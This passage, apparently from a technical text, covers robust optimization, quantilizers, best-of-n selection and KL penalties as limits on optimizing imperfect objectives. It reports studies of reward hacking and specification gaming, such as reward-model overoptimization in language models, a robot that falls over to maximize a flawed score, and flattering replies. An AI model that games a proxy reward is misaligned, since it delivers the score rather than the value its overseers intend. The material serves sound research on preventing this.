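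One such measure is the *Wasserstein distance*, which treats a distribution as a pile of sand. It is the average distance that the sand has to travel, under the most economical plan, to turn one pile into the other. If moving demand by one unit changes the loss by at most $L$, moving it by $r$ units on average can change the expected loss by at most $Lr$. Hence, for every distribution $P$ within distance $r$ of the data,

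$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,z)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x,z_i) + L(x)\,r.$$

The worst case over the set is thus at most the sample average plus a penalty on sensitivity, and Kuhn and colleagues give conditions under which it equals this bound. For a portfolio, $L$ is the length of the vector of holdings, so the penalty is the same one that an ellipsoidal uncertainty set puts on extreme positions.

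The robust formulation makes the shop's forecast more cautious but doesn't change its order. Losing one unit of demand costs at most \$5 whatever the order, so for small $r$ every order near the sample-average choice gets the same penalty of $5r$.

*Divergences* measure distance by how much the probabilities change instead of how far the values move. Suppose the adversary can give day $i$ a weight $w_i$ in place of $1/n$, with a limit on the chi-squared divergence:

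$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (n w_i - 1)^2 \le \rho.$$

The new weights raise the average loss by $\frac1n\sum (nw_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on day $i$ and $\bar\ell$ is the plain average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this increase is at most $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. The increase can reach this bound if the weights required are all nonnegative. Guarding against this reweighting therefore means penalizing variability in the losses.

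This does change the order, because a shop that stocks more loses more on a slow day. The table uses the true normal distribution as the center of the set, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of having few records.

| Penalty $\sqrt\rho$ | Order | Average profit | Standard deviation of daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | \$242.0 | \$100 |
| 0.1 | 105 | \$241.8 | \$96 |
| 0.2 | 102 | \$241.2 | \$92 |
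| 0.4 | 97 | \$238.5 | \$83 |

Doubling the penalty roughly doubles the reduction in variability, but it quadruples the loss of average profit, which starts out tiny. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, argue that the method's main benefit is that a little robustness significantly reduces the variance of results on new data, while its effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller. This happens because average profit is flat around its maximum, so small moves away from that point reduce it very little, while variability need not be flat there.

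### The guarantee and its assumptions

A planner can use the data to build an ambiguity set that contains the true distribution with a probability of, say, 95 percent. When it does, the true expected loss of every decision is no higher than its worst-case expected loss over the set. As in robust optimization, this includes the decision that the solver picks, so the worst-case loss avoids the optimistic bias of the sample average.

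The guarantee concerns average profit over many days, so profit on any particular day can be lower. It assumes that the records are independent draws from the distribution that the decision will face, which was not true of the airline's sales records in the spiral-down example. For Wasserstein sets, the standard result also requires that extreme values be very rare.

Guaranteeing that a Wasserstein set contains the true distribution takes a lot of data when many quantities are uncertain. With $d$ uncertain quantities ($d$ above 2), halving the set's radius while keeping this guarantee takes $2^d$ times as much data, so a planner with ten products would need about a thousand times as many records. Kuhn and colleagues describe this rate as essentially the best possible in general, although special structure, such as a linear prediction model, can avoid it. A divergence set around a finite list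 of records never contains the true distribution if true demand can take any value in a range, so researchers have to justify divergence sets by other arguments.

Planners may do better with a smaller set than the guarantee requires. Gotoh and colleagues warn that fixing a confidence level such as 90 percent, regardless of the data and the objective, can lead to very conservative solutions. They suggest resampling the data to estimate the mean and variance each level of robustness would give, then using those estimates to choose a level.

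### Does it beat plain sample averages?

A guarantee that a decision will do no worse than its forecast doesn't mean that it will do better than another decision. Researchers compare decisions by their *regret* (also called excess risk), the difference between a decision's true expected loss and the lowest possible one. For the shop's sample-average order, regret averages about \$47 divided by the number of days of records. A better method might reduce the 47, which would be a *first-order* improvement, or it might reduce only smaller terms that shrink faster as data accumulate.

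In *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lam and Wang (2026) show that a broad class of methods, including distributionally robust optimization, can achieve at most the second kind of improvement unless they use correct additional information. An earlier impossibility result by Lam and later work by Gotoh and colleagues support this conclusion, and tests on practical benchmarks have found only limited gains.

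Whether a robust method improves on the plain one depends on the data in ways that are hard to guess. In one of Lam and Wang's examples, a chi-squared set significantly improves ordinary least-squares regression if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly heavy tails, but not if they are normal. For regression that minimizes absolute errors, the reverse is true. In the two cases without a gain, the plain method is already the maximum likelihood estimator, so the chi-squared set cannot improve it at this order.

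Lam and Wang also find that first-order gains require a robustness setting that stays roughly constant as data accumulate. The usual advice is to shrink it, which eventually removes these gains. Their method significantly reduced costs in eight of nine combinations of real data set and estimator, on newsvendor problems where the shop also observes features that help predict demand.

These results are mostly about large samples and measure average performance, so they don't rule out gains when data are scarce or contradict the finding about variance. A planner who wants steadier results or a forecast that isn't too optimistic has good reasons to use an ambiguity set. The case is much weaker for someone who has plenty of data and cares only about the average.

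### When the family of distributions is wrong

Knowing the right kind of distribution is one form of additional information that helps. If the shop knows that demand is normal, it can estimate the mean and standard deviation from its records and order the 60th percentile of the fitted distribution. With many records, its average regret is about \$30 divided by the number of days, compared with \$47 divided by the number of days for the sample-average method. The regret is lower because the fitted percentile depends on all the records, while the sample-average order depends mostly on the few records near the percentile.

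This method is called *estimate-then-optimize*. *Integrated estimation* also assumes a family of distributions, but it picks the member whose recommended decision would have cost least on the past data, even if another member fits the data better. For a single product, some mean and standard deviation will produce any order the shop might place, so integrated estimation gives the same order as the sample average. The two methods differ when a few parameters determine many decisions.

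*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the family contains the true distribution and there is enough data, estimate-then-optimize is best, integrated estimation second and sample averages last. The ranking applies to the whole distribution of regret, so the better method's regret is no more likely to exceed any given threshold. The proof relies on the classical result that no regular estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood in large samples.

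If the family doesn't contain the true distribution, the ranking reverses. Suppose the shop's demand is exponential with a mean of 100, so it has many slow days and a few very busy ones. A fitted normal distribution has the right mean and standard deviation, both 100, but leads to an order of 125 when the best order is 92. The wrong family costs the shop about \$10 a day out of a possible \$117, and more data won't reduce this loss. The regret of sample averages is about \$150 divided by the number of days, or about \$1.50 after 100 days.

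Elmachtoub and colleagues tested this on five products whose average demands were all multiples of one unknown number. With 10 to 50 records and the correct model, the methods ranked as the theorem predicts. When the model had the wrong standard deviations, the order reversed, although integrated estimation could partly offset the error by fitting a different value for the unknown number. They caution that a correct model may need so many parameters that a simpler, wrong one does better on limited data.

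Taken literally, the theorem implies that the ranking flips as soon as the model is at all wrong, and every real model is. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore derive comparisons that depend on how wrong the model is. They find that integrated estimation is less likely to produce a large regret when the model is clearly wrong, while estimate-then-optimize can have the advantage when the model is nearly right.

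In October 2025, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, added the case in between. They compare the size of the model's error with the noise from having limited data:

| Model error compared with sampling noise | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | Estimate-then-optimize | Integrated estimation | Sample averages |
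| Similar | Depends on the problem | | |
| Much larger | Sample averages | Integrated estimation | Estimate-then-optimize |

When the two are similar, sample averages have the least bias and estimate-then-optimize has the least variance. Integrated estimation falls between them on both measures, and it had the lowest regret in the simulations of this case.

### Errors that barely affect the decision

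Lan and colleagues also find that the direction of a model's error can matter as much as its size. Their example uses the family of normal distributions with a fixed standard deviation and an unknown mean. To apply it to the shop, suppose the true density of demand is the normal density multiplied by $1 + 0.2z$, where $z = (D-100)/30$. This density isn't normal, so the family is wrong, but the change acts mostly like a shift to the right, which the fitted mean can follow. The shop therefore orders 113.6 units, close to the best order of 113.4.

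Multiplying the original density by $1 + 0.2(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ instead produces an error of the same size by the measure that Lan and colleagues use, but it widens the distribution without moving its mean. The fitted model doesn't change, so the shop orders 107.6 when it should order 108.8, a mistake about six times as large as the first. This ratio grows as the model error shrinks, because the first mistake shrinks with the square of the model error and the second only in proportion to it.

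In general, a model error is nearly harmless if adjusting the model's own parameters would have almost the same effect on the distribution. This can hold even when the error is much larger than the sampling noise. However, the theory assumes that the error shrinks as data accumulate, but more slowly than the noise, so it doesn't cover a model that stays badly wrong, like the normal curve fitted to exponential demand.

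A model can be far from the truth and still lead to the best decision. *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization* (Bennouna, Amin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options that really cost 1, 2 and 2. One model predicts costs of 10, 1.1 and 1, and another predicts 1, 3 and 100. The first model is much closer to the truth, at a distance of about 9 compared with 98, but it selects the third option, which costs twice as much as the first option. The second model correctly selects the first option. A popular form of integrated estimation also selects the first model here, so taking the decision into account helps only if the method does it accurately.

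Bennouna and colleagues therefore measure the error of a family of models by how far the best decision it can produce falls short of the optimal one. A family containing the second model has no error by this measure, even though that model predicts 100.

### A loss function that leaves something out

All of these methods vary the distribution and keep the loss function $\ell$ fixed. The guarantee applies only to the expected value of $\ell$, so it is less useful the more $\ell$ leaves out.

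Suppose the shop loses another \$5 in future business whenever a customer finds the shelf empty, and its loss function doesn't include this. With normal demand, the best order is then 125 units, worth \$216 a day after counting the lost business. The order chosen using sample averages approaches 108 units as records accumulate, which is worth only \$199 a day. More records of demand don't fix this, because they contain no information about what happens after a customer leaves.

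A Wasserstein set leaves the order at 108, and Scarf's rule lowers it to 106. The chi-squared penalty lowers it much further, to 97 at $\sqrt\rho = 0.4$, because a smaller stock makes recorded profit steadier. More customers then leave with nothing. The method guarantees an average profit of about \$205 under every distribution in the set. The shop records a profit of \$238, but the plan is worth \$171 after accounting for the lost business.

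## How hard to optimize an objective known to be imperfect

The shop that ignored lost customers could have fixed its plan by adding them to the loss function, but only after someone had thought of them. A planner who suspects that the objective leaves something out, but doesn't know what, can instead limit how far the solver departs from ordinary decisions. People already live with the side effects of those decisions, including side effects nobody has written down. The planner then has to choose how hard to optimize.

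### Choosing at random from the best few percent

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple limit of this kind in a 2016 workshop paper (announced in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A *quantilizer* takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the value the model assigns them, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=1$, it imitates ordinary behavior. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action in the distribution.

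Let $D(a)$ be the ordinary probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the cost that the model omits, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

The proof uses nothing about the cost except that it is never negative, so nobody has to know what it is. Suppose Dantzig had collected the menus that dieters normally eat and picked one at random from the most filling tenth. On average it would have contained at most ten times the normal amount of salt, even though his model ignored salt. (The real figure would be much lower, because no normal menu includes 200 bouillon cubes.)

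A quantilizer achieves the highest average model value of any rule with the same guarantee. If a rule made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as its usual probability $D(a)$, it would break the guarantee whenever that action carried all the omitted cost. A rule therefore does best by raising the top-scoring actions to the maximum probability, $D(a)/q$, as a quantilizer does.

A system told only to reach a good enough score might do so by building another system that maximizes the score. MIRI points out that a quantilizer would rarely do this if such delegation is rare among the ordinary actions it samples from.

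### Taking the best of n

A more common method, *best-of-n*, draws $n$ ordinary actions and takes the one with the highest score. An action $a$ can win only if it is drawn, which has probability at most $nD(a)$. The average omitted cost is therefore at most $n$ times that of ordinary actions, the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

The limit is nearly exact for a rare action that always gets the highest score. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 is a disaster that also scores highest. The highest-scoring of 10 actions is then a disaster about once in 1,000 tries, the highest-scoring of 1,000 almost once in 10, and a full search finds the disaster every time.

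If model values are normally distributed, the expected maximum over $n$ actions grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The table gives the average gain in model value over an ordinary action, in standard deviations.

| $n$ | Worst-case factor on omitted cost | Gain, best of $n$ | Gain, quantilizer with $q=1/n$ | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.67 | 3.03 |
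| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 3.72 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain but multiplies the possible omitted loss by 100. A planner who can estimate $k$, the average omitted loss of an ordinary action, can use that estimate to choose $q$, the top fraction to pick from. The quantilizer guarantees an average true value of at least the average score of that fraction minus $k/q$. This guarantee is highest at the top 2.6 percent if $k$ is 0.01 standard deviations, and at the top 18 percent if $k$ is 0.1.

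### What the guarantee needs from ordinary behavior

The guarantee is useful only if the average omitted cost of ordinary actions is small relative to $q$. If 1 percent of ordinary actions are disasters, the guarantee for $q=0.01$ allows every chosen action to be a disaster.

The omitted effects also have to be mostly harms. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unmodelled benefit of 100 and half an unmodelled harm of 100. They average out to zero, but the top-scoring tenth could consist entirely of harmful actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's proof to this case. If omitted effects average at least $-k$ and are never better than $B$, the quantilizer's average is at least

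$$-\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,B.$$

For $q = 0.01$, each unit of possible benefit weakens the guarantee by 99 units. If omitted effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Repeated decisions are another difficulty. A trading program that picks from the better half of ordinary orders 20 times can make a particular sequence of orders about a million times as likely ($2^{20}$). If the harm from each order adds up, the total is still at most doubled. But if the harm comes from the pattern of orders, such as one that sets off a market crash, that harm can become about a million times as likely. Treating the whole sequence as one action avoids this, but requires a distribution of ordinary sequences.

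Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recordings of human players as the ordinary distribution. Each game had a flawed score. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximize those points fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, one of which, the pinball game, was the only game that met the theorem's conditions. Carey's programs learned from a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

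### Penalties as worst-case planning

Developers of language models usually limit optimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward model's score during training. The penalty grows as the model's policy, which gives the probability of each action, departs from a *reference policy*, typically the same model before this training. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ under the new policy $\pi$, where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. A quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most $\ln(1/q)$ from ordinary behavior, and best-of-n has about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

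This penalty is equivalent to robust optimization over a set of altered rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] - \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;=\; \min_{\Delta:\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta\Delta}]\le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[V-\Delta].$$

Here $\Delta(a)$ is the amount by which the model may overstate the value of action $a$. To see why, apply Jensen's inequality:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta\Delta}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\beta\Delta - \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

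If the left side is at most zero, the average overstatement can't exceed $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$. It reaches that limit when $\Delta = \frac1\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, so the worst case subtracts the most from the actions that the new policy has made much more likely.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain et al., 2021) and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans et al., 2022) show that, for sequences of decisions, adding a penalty to the objective amounts to planning against uncertain rewards. The second paper shows this for a whole family of divergence penalties. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman et al., 2021) shows the converse, that planning against any set of uncertain rewards amounts to adding a penalty.

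The penalty therefore determines which errors the plan can withstand. The table shows the largest overestimate that each limit covers for a single rare action.

| Limit on departure | Overestimates covered | Action with ordinary probability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ at most 1 | $6.9/\beta$ | $13.8/\beta$ |
| Chi-squared penalty | standard deviation at most $s$ | $32s$ | $1{,}000s$ |
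| Quantilizer | average at most $k$ | $1{,}000k$ | $1{,}000{,}000k$ |

The guarantee from a KL penalty depends on the model's errors growing slowly as actions become rarer. If the errors have heavy tails, the average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$ is infinite and the guarantee fails. None of these limits corrects a fault already common in the reference policy. For example, if a language model flatters users in most replies, penalizing departures from that model won't stop the flattery.

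### Choosing a strength from a correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the chi-squared penalty into a guarantee that starts from one number, the correlation $r$ between model value and true value under the reference policy. Measure both in standard deviations from their reference averages. Model value then equals $r$ times true value plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an unrelated error with variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two policies. Hence

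$$\text{gain in true value} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\text{gain in model value} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For best-of-n with no tied scores, $\chi^2 = (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. With normal scores and a correlation of 0.8, this gives:

| Candidates | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain if errors are normal and independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
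| 100 | −2.13 | 2.01 |

The guaranteed gain is largest at about five candidates and disappears soon after 20, but with ordinary noise the true gain keeps rising. Someone who knows only the correlation can't tell which case applies. A planner who wants to consider more candidates than the guarantee covers needs evidence about the errors among high-scoring actions.

### Bonuses and targets

Economists have a similar result about pay. George Baker's papers *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) ask how large a bonus a firm should attach to a measure that doesn't quite match its goal. In a simple version, a worker divides effort among several tasks, described by a vector $a$, at a personal cost of $\tfrac12|a|^2$. The firm gains $f\cdot a$ but can only measure $g\cdot a$, and it pays a bonus of $b$ per measured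 unit. The worker then chooses $a = bg$, and the total gain to both sides is

$$b\,(f\cdot g) - \tfrac12 b^2|g|^2, \qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad b^* = \frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between goal and measure. The best bonus shrinks as this angle grows, and the total gain is then only $\cos^2\theta$ of what a perfect measure would allow.

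For example, suppose a unit of real work and a unit of gaming each raise the measure by 1, but only the work has value. A bonus of 1 would be ideal if gaming were impossible. When gaming is possible, a worker offered that bonus puts equal effort into both, and the total gain is zero. The best bonus is then one half, which achieves half the gain that a perfect measure would. If a unit of gaming raised the measure by 2, the best bonus would be one fifth.

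Baker's model depends on how extra effort changes the measure and the goal, which may not be clear from past data. Sales and customer satisfaction might have risen together for years, but a large bonus for sales could still lead staff to pressure customers.

Another approach is to fix a target instead of a bonus or a penalty. In *Robust Satisficing* (2023), Long, Sim and Zhou have the planner choose an acceptable expected loss $\tau$, slightly worse than the best one. The solver then looks for the decision with the smallest *fragility* $\kappa$ such that

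$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,z)] \le \tau + \kappa\, d(P,\hat P) \quad\text{for every distribution } P,$$

where $d$ measures the distance from the estimated distribution $\hat P$. The expected loss may exceed the target if the estimate is wrong, but only in proportion to how wrong it is. A manager may find it easier to say how much profit to give up than to choose the size of an ambiguity set.

If the shop measures distance by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, fragility is essentially the standard deviation of its daily profit. If it accepts an average daily profit of \$238.50 instead of \$242, it orders 97 units, as it did with the chi-squared penalty of 0.4, and even more customers go without the product. With a modest profit target, the solver no longer maximizes profit, but it still minimizes fragility, which may worsen something the model omits.

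### Overoptimized reward models

Language models have provided the most detailed measurements of how true value changes with optimization strength. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of collecting human judgments by letting a large "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimized language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

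$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. It has the same shape as Baker's formula, though for a different reason. Baker's worker wastes costly effort, while here the text itself gets worse.

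In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) calls this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-$n$. That can't be true for every kind of error, because with independent normal errors the true value of the best of $n$ keeps rising however large $n$ gets.

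Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what is possible when only the reward model's average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary responses is known. Best-of-n can then fall short of a good response by up to roughly

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt n,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. $C$ is larger when good responses are rarer in the language model's output. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good response, and the second is the risk of choosing one that the reward model overrates. More candidates reduce the first risk and increase the second.

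Their alternative uses a chi-squared penalty. It sets a threshold for the score and picks a response with probability proportional to how far the response's score exceeds that threshold. Drawing more candidates doesn't weaken the method's guarantee, because a separate setting controls how strongly it favors high scores. The table compares the method with picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. It shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response, on school math problems (GSM8K) and on the math and chemistry questions of a multiple-choice exam (MMLU).

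| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, penalized | MMLU, best of 8,192 | MMLU, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

The penalty prevented the losses from the weakest reward model, but switching to a better reward model helped more. Many of the differences between the two methods are within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues report the penalized results at the best setting they found.

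Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this method is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. (Block co-wrote both papers.) They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. If the network predicts badly for a new response, they treat that response as unusual and lower its score. On GSM8K, with a different language model and the OASST reward model, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 percent accuracy and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 candidates. With the correction, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1 percent.

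On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. The correction kept accuracy at 11.0 percent, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response gave 22.1 percent. The reward model did more harm than good here, and it was apparently best to optimize its score hardly at all.

More data justify a stronger search, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which responses have normally distributed true values with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ pairwise comparisons as training data and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true value can't exceed

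$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37 percent. The formula suggests stopping at a $K$ of about $\ln(pM)$, so for best-of-n the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The highest true gain closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

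### Robots that trust a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on simulated robots. A program proposed several short movements, a second simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted score. The researchers deliberately put errors in the second simulator.

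Across 60 tasks, the robot safely completed 43.8 percent when it took the first movement, 47.0 percent when it used a faulty simulator to choose from 75 movements, and 49.8 percent when the simulator was accurate. Searching with the faulty simulator therefore helped on average, but in some tasks it made the results much worse. When handing over a can of soda, the robot succeeded safely in 50 percent of attempts when choosing from 5 movements and 10 percent when choosing from 75. Khattar and colleagues selected such tasks because they showed the effect, and each figure for a single task comes from only ten attempts.

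Filtering out movements that the simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem. For one type of error, when the best remaining movement was chosen, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no rule that relied on the same predictions could have removed them.

The robot did slightly better when it picked movements with probabilities that rose exponentially with their scores than when it always picked the top-scoring one. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form. With the best settings, safe completion rose by about four percentage points for two types of error and by one point for the third. No single setting was best for all three.

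### What a limit gives up

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limiting the amount of optimization as a safety measure because this restricts planning everywhere and significantly reduces performance. It is more favorable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. In one approach, training rewards each step based on whether an overseer approves of it, regardless of what happens later. The system then has no incentive to set up a trick that would increase its reward several steps later.

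Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments show how much the cost of a limit can vary. They trained policies on flawed objectives in five settings, and without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. In the traffic simulation, for instance, cars rewarded for average speed blocked a highway on-ramp so that traffic on the highway could move freely. In three of the settings, the gain from training on the true objective gives a rough idea of what a limit costs:

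| Setting | Share of that gain achieved with the best penalty |
|---|---|
| Insulin dosing | 86% |
| Traffic control | 84% |
| Pandemic restrictions | 21% |

These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the best penalty strength for each setting, which someone without access to the true objective couldn't identify. The results also depended on what was penalized. With insulin, penalizing unusual doses achieved nothing, since small changes in dose can add up to dangerous blood sugar levels. The 86 percent figure came from penalizing unusual combinations of blood sugar and dose.

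The objection that limiting optimization gives up good solutions is strongest when those solutions are very rare in ordinary behavior. If one attempt in a billion succeeds, a random choice from the best 1 percent will almost never be a success. A limit is unnecessary if people can check success exactly, as with a formal proof, because the score then matches the true value. Between these cases, a limit is most useful when ordinary behavior is already fairly good and the score is least reliable for unusual actions.

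Quantilizing also requires a starting distribution that people have reason to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but raises the question of where such a heap would come from. Records of human decisions are one source, though they may not suit new circumstances. For example, Louisville's older bus plans allowed children time for breakfast, but by 2023 the district no longer had enough drivers to run them.

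## Near-optimal alternatives and human revision of the model

A planner who distrusts the objective can also have the solver generate several plans that score almost equally well, and let people choose among them. People can then use knowledge that the model leaves out, without having to write it down first.

### Brill's argument

Planners with several goals usually consider only plans on the Pareto frontier and discard all others as inferior. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that the best plan may be among those discarded, because models of public decisions omit important goals. For example, a reservoir site that costs slightly more than another and supplies slightly less water may still be the better choice if the other site would flood a village.

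When a model leaves out a lot, its optimum is probably not the best real plan, because some other plan will probably gain more on the omitted goals than it loses on the modeled ones. Brill concluded that planners should use models to generate alternatives and prompt new ideas instead of expecting "the answer" from them.

Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, give an example of how much a small sacrifice can achieve:

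$$\text{maximize } x_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1 + x_2 \ge 101,\quad 99x_1 + x_2 \le 9901,\quad x_2 \le 100.$$

(The first inequality is printed the wrong way round in the source.) The only optimum is $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = 1$. If people also value $x_2$, they would probably prefer $x_1 = 99$, $x_2 = 100$, which gives up 1 percent of the objective for a hundred times as much $x_2$.

This works because each unit of $x_1$ can be traded for 99 units of $x_2$. In the earlier example of two goods with one budget, the exchange rate was one to one. Giving up 5 percent of the measured good there yields at best (0.95, 0.05), which is still worse than the starting point of (0.3, 0.3). The best allocation, (0.5, 0.5), has only half the maximum model value. Brill's argument therefore gives a reason to look below the optimum, but it doesn't show that a few percent is far enough.

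### Searching for different plans

The method that grew out of Brill's work is called *modeling to generate alternatives*. For a problem that minimizes a cost $f(x)$, it has three steps:

1. Solve the problem and record the lowest cost, $f^*$.
2. Replace the objective with a constraint, $f(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)f^*$, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra cost that people would accept.
3. Give the solver a new objective that favors plans unlike those already found, and repeat.

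An early version, Hop-Skip-Jump, minimizes use of whatever earlier plans relied on. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) instead minimizes and then maximizes chosen groups of variables, such as all onshore wind power. If the problem is linear, any total between the two extremes is also possible within the cost limit. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) maps the boundary of the near-optimal set and then samples plans from inside it.

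The snack bar's problem is small enough to do this by hand. If a dish may cost up to 5 percent more than the cheapest one, it can contain from about 9 to 22 grams of carrot, but it must contain at least 260 grams of pickled cucumber, compared with about 290 in the cheapest dish. The owner can therefore vary the carrot within this budget, but would need a larger one to serve a dish with far fewer pickles.

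To use such a list, people only have to judge the plans on it, as Anne Dantzig judged her husband's menus. If the list includes the model's optimum and they judge every plan correctly, their choice can't be worse than the optimum.

### Britain's electricity and the cheapest plan

If real decisions serve goals that cost models omit, real systems should cost more than the models' optimum. In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Trutnevyte (2016) checked this for British electricity from 1990 to 2014. Using historical costs and demand where she could find them, she computed the cheapest way to meet that demand and compared it with what the country built.

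The actual system cost 16 percent more than the optimum when future costs were discounted at 3.5 percent a year, and 12 percent more when they were discounted at 8 percent. To test whether inaccurate data could explain the gap, Trutnevyte repeated the comparison 500 times with randomly varied costs, demand and technology data. The gap was between 13 and 23 percent at the lower discount rate, and between 9 and 17 percent at the higher one.

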